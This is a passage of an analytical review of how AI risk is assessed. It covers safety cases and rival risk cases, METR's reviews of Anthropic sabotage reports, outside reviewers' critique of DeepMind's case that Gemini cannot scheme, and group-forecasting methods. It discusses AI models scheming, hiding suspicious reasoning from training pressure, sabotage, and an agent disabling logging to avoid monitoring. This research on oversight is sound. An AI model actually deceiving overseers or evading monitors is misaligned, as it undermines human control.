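METR (2026) answered both kinds of question about a single document. It reviewed the part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. But it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A single pass-or-fail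 verdict would have hidden the difference between METR's view of the evidence and its view of the conclusion.

The burden of proof also changes the effect of splitting an argument into steps. Adding a step to an argument for danger, like Carlsmith's, can make danger look less likely, while adding one to a safety case can make safety look less certain. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each one (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A reviewer with 95% confidence in each component would have only about 70% confidence in the fragment. The remaining 30% is doubt about the argument, not the chance of catastrophe, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails.

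### Putting the system on trial

Clymer and colleagues, who proposed judging an outside risk case alongside the safety case, suggest that regulators could fund organisations that specialise in finding faults, so that the critics put in at least as much expert effort as the developer. Ideally, the two sides would respond to each other several times and also meet in person. They model this on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts discuss a product, largely on the public record, and then vote.

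Barrett and colleagues give a psychological argument for a similar arrangement. People who build a safety case for their own system are likely to engage in motivated reasoning, looking for support for the conclusion they want. A developer might, for instance, test a model's hacking skills on tasks that are unlikely to reveal them. Critics who want to find faults will also be biased. Barrett and colleagues expect the two biases to cancel out, or at least to correct each other substantially, like those of the prosecution and the defence in court, but they don't test this.

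It isn't obvious what it would mean for the two sides' cases to cancel out when the probability is small. If the developer argues that the risk is 0.1% and the critics argue that it is 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%. A judge who thinks in ratios would put the midpoint at 1%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one. Neither midpoint is necessarily close to the true risk, and a judge who splits the difference gives both sides a reason to exaggerate.

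The two sides may also overlook the same things. They could spend months arguing about whether a model can deceive its overseers without asking what happens if an employee gives it access to the wrong server. The regulator would then have two frames instead of one, but everyone would be paying attention only to the dispute between them.

Whether a risk case adds anything new probably depends on what its writers read first. If they write it as a reply to the safety case, they will probably keep to its scope. If they start from a description of the system and its intended users, they can include harms that the developer never considered. Clymer and colleagues' proposal doesn't specify what the writers should read first.

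The order in which reviewers read the two cases could also matter, since people in Lawson and colleagues' experiment seemed to anchor on whichever version they read first. A regulator could check for this by having half of its reviewers read the risk case first and comparing their estimates with those of the other half.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how serious individual defeaters are. They had 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, play experts from different fields and estimate the probability that each of eight doubts about the cyberattack case was justified. Seven of the eight received between 62% and 73%, including the doubt that a developer would shut down a profitable system, which received 67%. The figures varied little when the researchers repeated the procedure, which they count as an advantage. But repeating the same questions can't show whether their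 wording affects the answers. The researchers could test this by also asking how likely it is that the developer would shut the system down.

### What six reviewers found in Google DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of reviewers departing from a developer's framing. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, it said, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances, such as who is monitoring it. A model that lacked either ability would therefore be safe in this respect, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked both.

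Six reviewers, who had little contact with DeepMind, each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Each first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then made its own model of the system and its own list of routes to severe harm, and went through DeepMind's argument step by step looking for defeaters. The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against the parts of the case its conclusion depends on. They praised the case's clarity but found important gaps in it as a basis for deploying a model.

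The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already pointed out. Five of the ten new ones are much the same objection, that DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, whereas its staff would use it with tools, stored memory and access permissions, which could make up for abilities it lacks. The reviewers write that such weaknesses became easier to see once they had modeled the system themselves. Their model of the system had 11 components, and they judged that DeepMind's tests covered only one.

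The reviewers did not sort their concerns by origin, but their descriptions allow a rough division.

| Concern | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|
| Nine of the 11 awareness tests check almost the same skill | Examining DeepMind's evidence |
| The case does not define "severe harm" | Checking DeepMind's claim |
| DeepMind assumes that human oversight works, with little evidence | Checking DeepMind's premises |
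| Tools, memory and permissions could supply what the model lacks | Considering the whole system in use |
| An employee's mistake could lead to severe harm even if the model has neither ability | Making an independent list of routes to harm |
| Staff could rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems | Making an independent list of routes to harm |
| Good test results don't show that the company handles updates and incidents well | Considering the company as well as the model |

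Reviewers could find the first three concerns just by reading DeepMind's argument carefully, but they found the other four by looking beyond it. In one of their scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, and a colleague approves a faulty change that brings down cloud services used by hospitals and airlines. The agent needs neither stealth nor awareness for this to happen.

The reviewers point out that the headline claim was not limited to scheming. It stated that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", which does not exclude an accident of this kind, though DeepMind could answer that the case was only meant to cover scheming. They suggest narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other routes to harm. Narrowing it would fix the argument but not reduce the danger, so somebody would still have to address that in another case.

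Some of the reviewers' own arguments are open to challenge. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers dispute this by citing a faulty software update by the company CrowdStrike, which disrupted 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The CrowdStrike update is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

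The reviewers also chose a frame when they decided what kind of document they were judging. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. They applied the standards for a deployment decision, and in one counter-case they argued that product tests can never be enough without evidence about a company's procedures and safety culture. Requiring such evidence is normal practice in aviation and nuclear power. But someone reading the case as a research paper might see many of the gaps as topics for future work.

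None of the three counter-cases is a full risk case. Each is meant to show that DeepMind hasn't ruled out severe harm, not that severe harm will occur. The reviewers rated some routes to harm as more plausible than others, but nobody had to defend an overall estimate of the danger against DeepMind's objections. The trial that Clymer and colleagues have in mind would require someone to do so.

It's also hard to tell how much the method contributed, because there was no comparison group. The reviewers said many of their concerns were already visible after the first independent reading, at least when they combined everyone's notes. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. Expertise, fresh eyes and combining six lists could therefore explain much of the result. But the team had studied the review method the week before, so it may already have influenced that first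 reading. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, and Barrett, the lead editor of both papers, had already recommended this approach in 2025.

A fair test would need several teams and a case with known flaws. The organisers could plant some errors in the argument and leave out some hazards. They would ask a random half of the teams to test the safety case, and the other half to write a risk case from a description of the system before reading the developer's argument. The second group should find more of the missing hazards but might find fewer of the errors. The organisers should also count false alarms, since people asked to argue for danger may report problems that don't exist.

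### Reviewing with the developer's help

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports stay closer to the developer's argument. Anthropic calls these documents risk reports, but it uses them to argue that the risk is very low, so they are much like safety cases. In the first, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions of their own that contribute to a later catastrophe, and described nine routes to this outcome. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR rated Anthropic's claim about each route and agreed that low risk on all nine would mean low risk overall.

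In the next report, on Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed eight routes and no longer included leaks that harm the company. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that these eight were enough. It may have been right both times, since a route can be too unlikely to need separate treatment. But METR was assessing somebody else's list, and the mechanics overlooked missing causes when they did that kind of task.

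By working within Anthropic's structure, METR learned things that the DeepMind reviewers could not. It saw unpublished evidence, sent written questions and interviewed an employee. It asked how much training had put pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before answering, because such pressure might teach a model to hide suspicious reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, but when it looked again, it found that this might not be true and revised parts of the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones.

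METR has also sometimes gone beyond the developer's argument. In its review of the section on automated research, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could substantially speed up AI research before it can do all of the work, which could also contribute to a catastrophe.

In the same review, METR criticised Anthropic's survey of its own staff about the model for its small sample, overly coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Two months earlier, METR had complained that a small staff survey was the main evidence for limits on what Opus 4.6 could do without supervision. If the wording of such a survey shifts employees' answers, it also affects the safety argument, and reviewers who see only a summary of the results can't detect the effect.

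An outside group can avoid relying on the developer's list by writing its own assessment, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But this creates other pressures. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A trial like the one Clymer and colleagues propose would need critics who can make an unflattering claim without worrying about their access to the next model.

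## Does discussion among panel members weaken or strengthen framing?

Discussion can weaken or strengthen framing, depending largely on whether the members have read different descriptions. If everyone has read the same wording, discussion usually leaves some of the wording's effect in place and can strengthen it. If members have read opposing wordings, discussion tends to shrink or remove the effect. This evidence comes from short experiments, mostly with students. In the longest organised debate about AI risk, experts and superforecasters all read the same questions, and few changed their minds.

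### Groups that read one wording and groups that read two

In *Group diversity and decision quality* (2011), the psychologist Ilan Yaniv gave each person one of two wordings of a choice between a risky and a risk-free option, recorded the person's preference, and then had people consider the same problem or a related one in groups. When all the members had read the same wording, the groups' preferences were more extreme than the members' own, so the framing effect grew. When a group contained readers of both wordings, their preferences converged and the framing effect fell to zero.

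Mixed groups can show no framing effect without reaching a better answer, because members who agree on one answer no longer differ by wording. In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure program when they read about lives saved and 22% when they read about deaths. If mixed groups chose it 47% of the time, the effects of the two wordings would have cancelled out. If they chose it 72% of the time, the members who read about lives saved would have prevailed.

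Druckman reported a similar pattern in 2004. Wording influenced people much less after they had talked with others who had read the opposite version, while talking with people who had read the same version reduced the effect less reliably. In his 2001 experiment, telling some participants which American political party supported each program also weakened the framing effect. But people who follow a trusted adviser are relying on that adviser's judgment, which a frame may also have influenced. If a panel defers to its most respected member, the description she read could therefore affect the whole panel's assessment.

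Earlier experiments found conflicting results for groups whose members share a frame. *From individual preference construction to group decisions* (Milch, Weber and colleagues, 2009) describes two of them. In 1986, Neale and colleagues had people answer several problems alone and then in groups, with the same wording each time, and found a smaller framing effect in the groups. In 1993, Paese and colleagues used a version of the disease problem and found a larger effect in groups given the same wording both times, at least when the problem was about gains. The effect was smaller in groups whose members had first read the opposite wording alone.

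Milch and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 34 groups of three. The members of each group already knew each other from student clubs, laboratories or offices, whereas most such studies use strangers. They read that a virus would infect 600 students at their university and chose between a program with a certain outcome and a gamble. Every member of a group read the same wording.

| Who decided | Chose gamble, "protected" wording | Chose gamble, "infected" wording |
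|---|---|---|
| 54 individuals, before any discussion | 50% | 80% |
| 34 groups, after discussion | 56% | 82% |

Framing produced a gap of 30 points among individuals and 26 among groups. The groups' gap was not statistically significant on its own, but there were so few groups that chance alone would typically move it by about 15 points. The experiment gives no good evidence that discussion reduced the framing effect, though a moderate reduction could easily have gone undetected.

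Individuals mentioned helping or saving people about twice as often when they had read about protection as when they had read about infection, but this difference largely disappeared in the groups' written reasons after discussion. Groups that had read about infection still mentioned illness or death about five times as often as groups that had read about protection. Discussion seems to have led groups to consider the positive side of the problem whichever version they had read, without removing the negative emphasis of the infection version.

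Certainty appeared to matter most. Nine of the 12 groups whose written reasons mentioned a certain outcome chose the sure program, while 20 of the other 22 chose the gamble. Groups wrote their reasons after deciding, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds. If the reasons are accurate, though, a single remark such as "at least we know we'll protect 200" could determine a group's choice, and the wording of the problem affects whether somebody makes that remark.

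In a second task, Milch and colleagues offered groups and individuals a choice between some prize money now and more in three months, described either as delaying the payment or as bringing it forward. Groups that had not seen the problem before were more patient when the choice was described as a delay, while individuals showed the opposite pattern. The two versions used different sums, so this wasn't strict equivalence framing, but the result suggests that groups don't simply strengthen or weaken their members' individual reactions, which makes their choices harder to predict.

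### How a group can strengthen a frame without anyone being persuaded

Majority voting alone can strengthen a framing effect, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five people read the disease problem and adopt whichever program most of them prefer. Individually, 28% of people choose the gamble when they read about lives saved, and 78% choose it when they read about deaths. A majority of five would choose it about 14% of the time in the first case and 93% in the second, so the gap grows from 50 percentage points to 79.

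Majority voting has the opposite effect when most people prefer the same option under both wordings. If 80% of individuals choose the gamble under one wording and 95% under the other, a five-person panel voting by majority will choose it about 94% of the time under the first and nearly 100% under the second, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to six. This may be one reason experiments with different problems have given different results. Panels that report a median probability avoid the amplification, but a wording that doubles every member's estimate also doubles the median.

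A second mechanism is that people in a discussion tend to talk about what they all know. In *Group decision making*, Collins describes a study by Stasser and Titus in which groups chose between candidates for student government president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers gave each member only a part of the information that favoured a worse candidate. These groups rarely chose the best candidate, even though their members together had the information they needed to do so.

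Some of this could happen by chance. Suppose each of five panellists has a 40% chance of mentioning any consideration she has in mind. If all five have it in mind, the probability that somebody mentions it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If only one does, the probability is 40%. A frame gives everyone the same considerations, so the group is likely to discuss them at length. For example, if a safety case emphasises that a monitor caught 47 of 50 attempts at sabotage, all five reviewers will think about the detection rate, but perhaps only one will wonder what the other three attempts could have done, and she may not bring it up.

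Repetition can then make the shared view more extreme. Milch and colleagues cite research on group discussion, going back to the 1970s, which finds that the number and persuasiveness of arguments for risk or caution depend on what members preferred at the start. These two factors also help predict which way the group shifts. A member who arrives with two reasons for caution may hear three more from people who read the same description. She learns from them, but they are a biased selection of the available arguments.

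Having an opinion beforehand can make it harder to use what others know. In experiments by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, people read a transcript of a group discussion that contained enough information to find the best option. Those who had already formed a preference did worse than those who started with no information. Milch and colleagues expected the same problem in their virus task, but detected no difference between groups whose members had decided beforehand and groups whose members had not.

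Groups may be poor at noticing any of this. In a 1989 study that Collins cites, 98% of participants thought their group's judgements were more accurate than those of at least half the other groups. So a panel's confidence after a good discussion is weak evidence that the wording of the question didn't influence its judgement.

### Four months of argument about extinction

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the combined teams debated the questions again before members submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

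In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Avital Morris reports that the two sides disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions where they had differed most. The organisers had expected them to move closer together. The AI experts' final median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, still about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

This seems to conflict with Yaniv's finding that mixed groups converge, but the groups were mixed in different ways. Yaniv assigned people a wording shortly before they met, and they had little reason to defend the preference it produced. In the tournament, both sides read the same question but disagreed about the answer, and many of the experts had held their views for years. They may have brought different frames, such as thinking of AI as an agent or as a tool, but nobody assigned or measured those frames.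 The question's wording never varied, so we can't learn from the tournament whether discussion reduces the effect of wording.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for the stalemate. They say the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if people looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

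The second finding is the stronger evidence, because misjudging other people's forecasts is a mistake whatever the truth about AI. The first need not be a mistake, since someone who thinks the danger will come from systems much more capable than today's should give high estimates for 2100 and ordinary ones for the next few years. Both findings are about the worried side, so they don't explain why the superforecasters, whose experience should have taught them to revise their forecasts, hardly changed them either.

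Participants have given more practical reasons. The two sides had been working for months by the time they met, and the organisers no longer required them to post on the forum, as they had during the first team stage. One participant blamed the result partly on loss of effort but thought biases on both sides mattered more, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another doubted that comment threads suited such a complicated subject and had wanted to arrange calls.

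Some people on each side also thought the other side didn't know enough. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey described taking part in the tournament. *The Extinction Tournament*, which counts McCluskey among the superforecasters more worried about AI, quotes McCluskey's impression of knowing as much about AI risk as any of the experts in the discussions. Another participant complained that most people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with substantial criticism of their arguments. People who think the other side is uninformed can reasonably remain unmoved by its forecasts, though they should still consider its arguments.

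### Which side forecast better?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could be due to chance.

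The experts did better on AI, although both groups had expected much slower progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
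| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters came closer on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

The AI results count against the superforecasters' views about how fast AI would improve, and anyone whose low estimate of extinction rested on slow progress should have raised it. But the results don't show that the experts' 3% was a better estimate than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because a person can expect rapid progress and still think extinction very unlikely. Across the participants, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any long-term risk. The 38 questions also covered several subjects, so a forecaster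 could do well overall without understanding AI.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) explains that the benefit of combining forecasts depends on people having some independent information and making unrelated errors. Errors are related if nearly everyone underestimates how fast AI will improve, or if everyone has read the same slanted wording.

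### Looking for evidence that would settle the dispute

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more structured debate called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In the plan Morris describes for such projects, each side would have to show that it understood the other's argument before rebutting it. Both sides would also agree in advance on "cruxes", near-future events that would change their estimates of the long-term risk.

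Forecasts changed only slightly in the project described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute the changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

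The search for cruxes also had limited success. The best early indicator the participants found would be expected to close only about one of the 20 points. Some algebra shows why this is so difficult. Suppose an event may or may not happen by 2030. A concerned forecaster gives it probability q_c and a sceptic gives it q_s. The sceptic will put the risk of catastrophe at s₁ if the event happens and s₀ if it doesn't. If the concerned forecaster's estimate stays higher in both cases, she should expect the gap to shrink by

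(q_c − q_s) × (s₁ − s₀).

If both sides think an event equally likely, the sceptic should expect no narrowing of their disagreement on average, however important the event is. It might bring them closer together if it happens, but then it should drive them apart by a corresponding amount if it doesn't. For an event to be a good crux, therefore, the sides must disagree about how likely it is, and the sceptic must be willing to change her estimate a lot if it happens.

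In the tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If his affirming it would raise a sceptic's estimate of catastrophe by ten percentage points, a concerned forecaster could expect the gap between their estimates to shrink by 0.8 points, which is ten points multiplied by the 8% difference between the two groups' forecasts. The two groups agreed on many other short-term questions, as Morris notes, so the answers to those questions can't show which group is right about 2100.

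### When the sceptics said 30%

The two sides in the adversarial collaboration gave much closer estimates when the question changed. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Severe harm here included outcomes less extreme than extinction, such as a large fall in human wellbeing. On the original question, the concerned group's final estimate had been more than 150 times the sceptics'.

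The new question covers more kinds of harm and a much longer period, so both sides should give it a higher probability, and the increase isn't a framing effect. But the answers show how much the original question left out. The sceptics thought advanced AI had nearly a one-in-three chance of eventually doing severe harm, though someone who saw only their answers about 2100 might conclude that they considered it safe.

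The two sets of answers also suggest where the sides disagree. If the sceptics' 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. They gave 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by then, so they must expect most of the danger to come later, to be less severe, or both. If the concerned group's 40% were spread evenly, about 3 percentage points would fall before 2100. They gave 20% for existential catastrophe alone, so they think at least half of the thousand-year risk falls in this century.

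The agreement may be less solid than it looks. Almost anything could happen in a thousand years, and people with no clear view may choose a figure near 50%. "Severe harm" could also mean different things to the two sides. For many decisions, the disagreement about timing matters more. A government deciding whether to restrict AI development this decade would act very differently on an estimate of 20% by 2100 than on one of 0.12%, even if everyone agreed about the year 3000. Reporting only the disagreement or only the agreement would be misleading, since both come from the same people's beliefs.

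### Who was on the panel?

Both groups answered the same question, so the difference between 3% and 0.38% came from who was in each group, not from the wording. The mix of such groups can determine a panel's overall result. Suppose every expert says 3% and every superforecaster says 0.38%. A panel of 60 superforecasters and 40 experts would have a median of 0.38%. If the organiser replaced 20 of the superforecasters with experts, the median would rise to 3% without anyone changing their forecast.

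The tournament's organisers recruited experts by contacting groups working on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. From several hundred applicants they chose 80, favouring those with the most expertise. Of these, 32 worked on AI, 15 on long-term risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and nine on climate. The 3% median therefore comes from a few dozen people at most.

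About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading threat to humanity. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk. This work may have given the experts knowledge that others lacked, but it also shows that they were unusually likely to have thought the risk worth working on before they joined the panel.

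Experts also dropped out of the tournament at a higher rate, about half of them compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project might be more open than their colleagues to unusual ideas, including arguments that AI could end humanity. Nobody seems to have tested this, but researchers who thought human extinction was too speculative to discuss would have had little reason to apply and even less to stay. If they had taken part, they might have lowered the experts' median, or they might have had no estimate to give.

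There was also no category of expertise specifically for people who study how companies, regulators or armies behave in a crisis, even though estimates of AI risk depend partly on whether somebody would stop a dangerous system in time. Some of the 15 generalists may have known about this subject, but the group experiments show that a consideration only one or two members have in mind is easily lost in discussion.

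Selection affects the adversarial collaboration even more strongly, because the organisers chose the sceptics for their low estimates of AI risk. Most were superforecasters, but two were experts in the field. One participant distinguished failing to persuade people selected for disagreeing from failing to persuade superforecasters chosen at random. The first is weaker evidence against the arguments for concern. Likewise, failing to persuade the concerned group is weaker evidence against the sceptics' arguments. The project's results therefore describe a dispute between two camps rather than the spread of opinion among experts.

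Choosing panel members with different backgrounds does not ensure that they see a question framed in different ways. Yaniv's groups became less dependent on wording because their members had read different descriptions, whatever their backgrounds. The tournament brought together people with different backgrounds but gave them all the same description of each question. If that description made extinction seem more or less likely to everyone, the merged teams had no member who had read another version and could point out the effect.

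## Which panel procedures bring more frames into view?

Panels tend to consider more sides of a case when members write down their reasons before hearing anyone else's, and then hear from people who really disagree with them. Several procedures use one or both of these steps, and some have made estimates more accurate. Researchers mostly don't know whether these procedures also reduce framing effects, because they have usually measured other outcomes, such as accuracy, confidence or the number of ideas people produce.

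### Looking for reasons to be wrong

The simplest procedure, consider-the-opposite, takes one person a few minutes. A panellist who has reached a judgement asks why it might be wrong, or how she would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this with students who held strong opinions about the death penalty and read studies of whether it deters murder. The students tended to find fault with whichever study contradicted them. Telling them to be fair and unbiased didn't help much, but it did help to ask them, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study's methods differently if its results had supported the other side.

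The method also works on some experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, showed a used car to people in the car trade, suggested a high or a low price, and asked what the car was worth. The suggested price influenced their valuations less when the experimenter first asked them what could be said against that price.

Neither experiment varied the framing of a question, and people can argue against a conclusion without noticing a second frame. The instruction in the death penalty study is more promising because it makes people imagine a specific alternative, much like rewriting a detection rate as a number of failures.

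Asking for too many reasons can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it hard and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. An organiser would do better to ask for two or three.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member privately writes down why. A panel reviewing an AI system could imagine that it approved the system and that a disaster followed a year later. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, has written that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The paper he cited, *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), found that people gave more reasons for an event when they had to treat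 it as certain. The researchers counted the reasons but didn't check whether the reasons were correct.

Klein, Veinott and Wiggins later tested the premortem on students assessing a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than criticising the plan or listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were overconfident, which the experiment couldn't show. A premortem is also a frame, because participants are asked only about failure. Support theory predicts that naming more ways to fail will make failure seem more likely, whatever the true risk. Organisers could check for this by having half the panel imagine instead that the system ran for ten years without serious harm and explain why.

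### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is a group member whose job is to argue against whatever the others favour. Having one seems better than having no critic. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986) that groups of business students made better recommendations with a devil's advocate than when they looked for consensus.

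Real disagreement appears to work better still. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely disagreed with groups in which one person played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas, whether or not the others knew what the devil's advocate really believed. In related work that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that hearing a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

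Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied 201 employees and managers who worked in groups of three. Groups that agreed from the start mostly looked for information supporting their favourite option. Here too, including a member who preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. Members can probably dismiss an assigned critic's objections more easily because she may not believe them. She may also stop arguing once she has done what the role requires.

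Pairing a safety case with a risk case may be less effective if the regulator hires critics to defend a position they don't hold. To get real dissent, an organiser has to recruit people who disagree, or collect private estimates and then group people whose answers differ. But even sincere opponents may share a frame, as the experts and superforecasters did when they argued about the same description of extinction.

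### Separate estimates, then an exchange

The Delphi method keeps answers anonymous so that senior or talkative members have less influence. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates, two in which they were less accurate, and two in which they tied. The studies weren't designed to measure framing effects, and many of them used students.

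Delphi panellists can exchange frames only through their written reasons. If they see just a median and a range, they learn that others disagree but not why. A facilitator usually condenses the reasons before panellists see them, and can leave out an unusual consideration. The wording of the question also normally stays the same in every round, and in the MIT Delphi study all the experts used the same definition of a catastrophe.

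The IDEA protocol (short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a group discussion. Each panellist first studies the question alone and gives the lowest and highest values she finds plausible, her best guess, and often her confidence that the truth lies in that range. Panellists then compare their answers and reasons in groups, with a facilitator who tries to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence but doesn't seek agreement. Finally, each panellist privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

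Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. Some of the largest improvements came from people who had misunderstood a question. However, most people changed their best guess on only about three of 13 questions.

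Estimates also improved after discussion in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, judged whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science had held up when other scientists repeated the studies. Of their 625 estimates, 254 moved closer to the right answer, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same.

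Participants' comments show that they picked up considerations from one another. One participant lowered an estimate from 75% to 40% after hearing counter-evidence and learning that the original researchers had run many tests on existing data. Another went from 70% to 50% after realising that the reported statistics didn't match the sample size. Participants who gave a wider range of reasons tended to be more accurate, although this range accounted for only about 17% of the variation in first-round accuracy.

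Neither study had a control group that revised its estimates without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Wintle and colleagues also didn't test whether discussion broadened anyone's reasoning. Since everybody read the same description of each question, neither study shows whether IDEA reduces framing effects.

A variant of IDEA gives panellists more control over the frame. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants first submitted issues for the panel to consider, then scored the combined list privately, discussed it and scored it again. Panellists could therefore raise issues the organisers hadn't thought of, whereas in an ordinary IDEA study they can only answer the organisers' questions. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes reviewing scientific papers with an IDEA-style procedure, and a panel judging a risk case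 could work in much the same way.

### Comparing rival explanations

Analysis of competing hypotheses seems well suited to bringing out frames because it makes people write down several explanations before they choose one. Richards Heuer developed it for intelligence analysts at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. She then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

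Suppose an AI agent switched off a logging program during a test. The columns might list three explanations: "software fault", "misread instruction" and "attempt to avoid monitoring". If the agent had also switched off an unrelated calendar program, that fact would fit the first two explanations better than the third. An analyst who thought only about the third might not have considered the calendar program relevant.

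The method has done poorly in trials with real analysts. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned it with colleagues who could work however they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Both groups gave higher probabilities when a hypothesis was unpacked into its parts, so the table didn't protect the trained group from this framing effect.

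A simple calculation helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. In a related trial with 50 analysts, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. Evidence was mixed on whether the method reduced their tendency to favour information supporting their first idea, and it may have made their judgements less consistent.

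One possible reason is that the table gives a strong finding and a weak one the same mark, so counting the marks against a hypothesis ignores how strongly each finding counts. A panel could still use the table to list rival explanations, but it should estimate their probabilities separately.

### IDEA on AI-assisted cyberattacks

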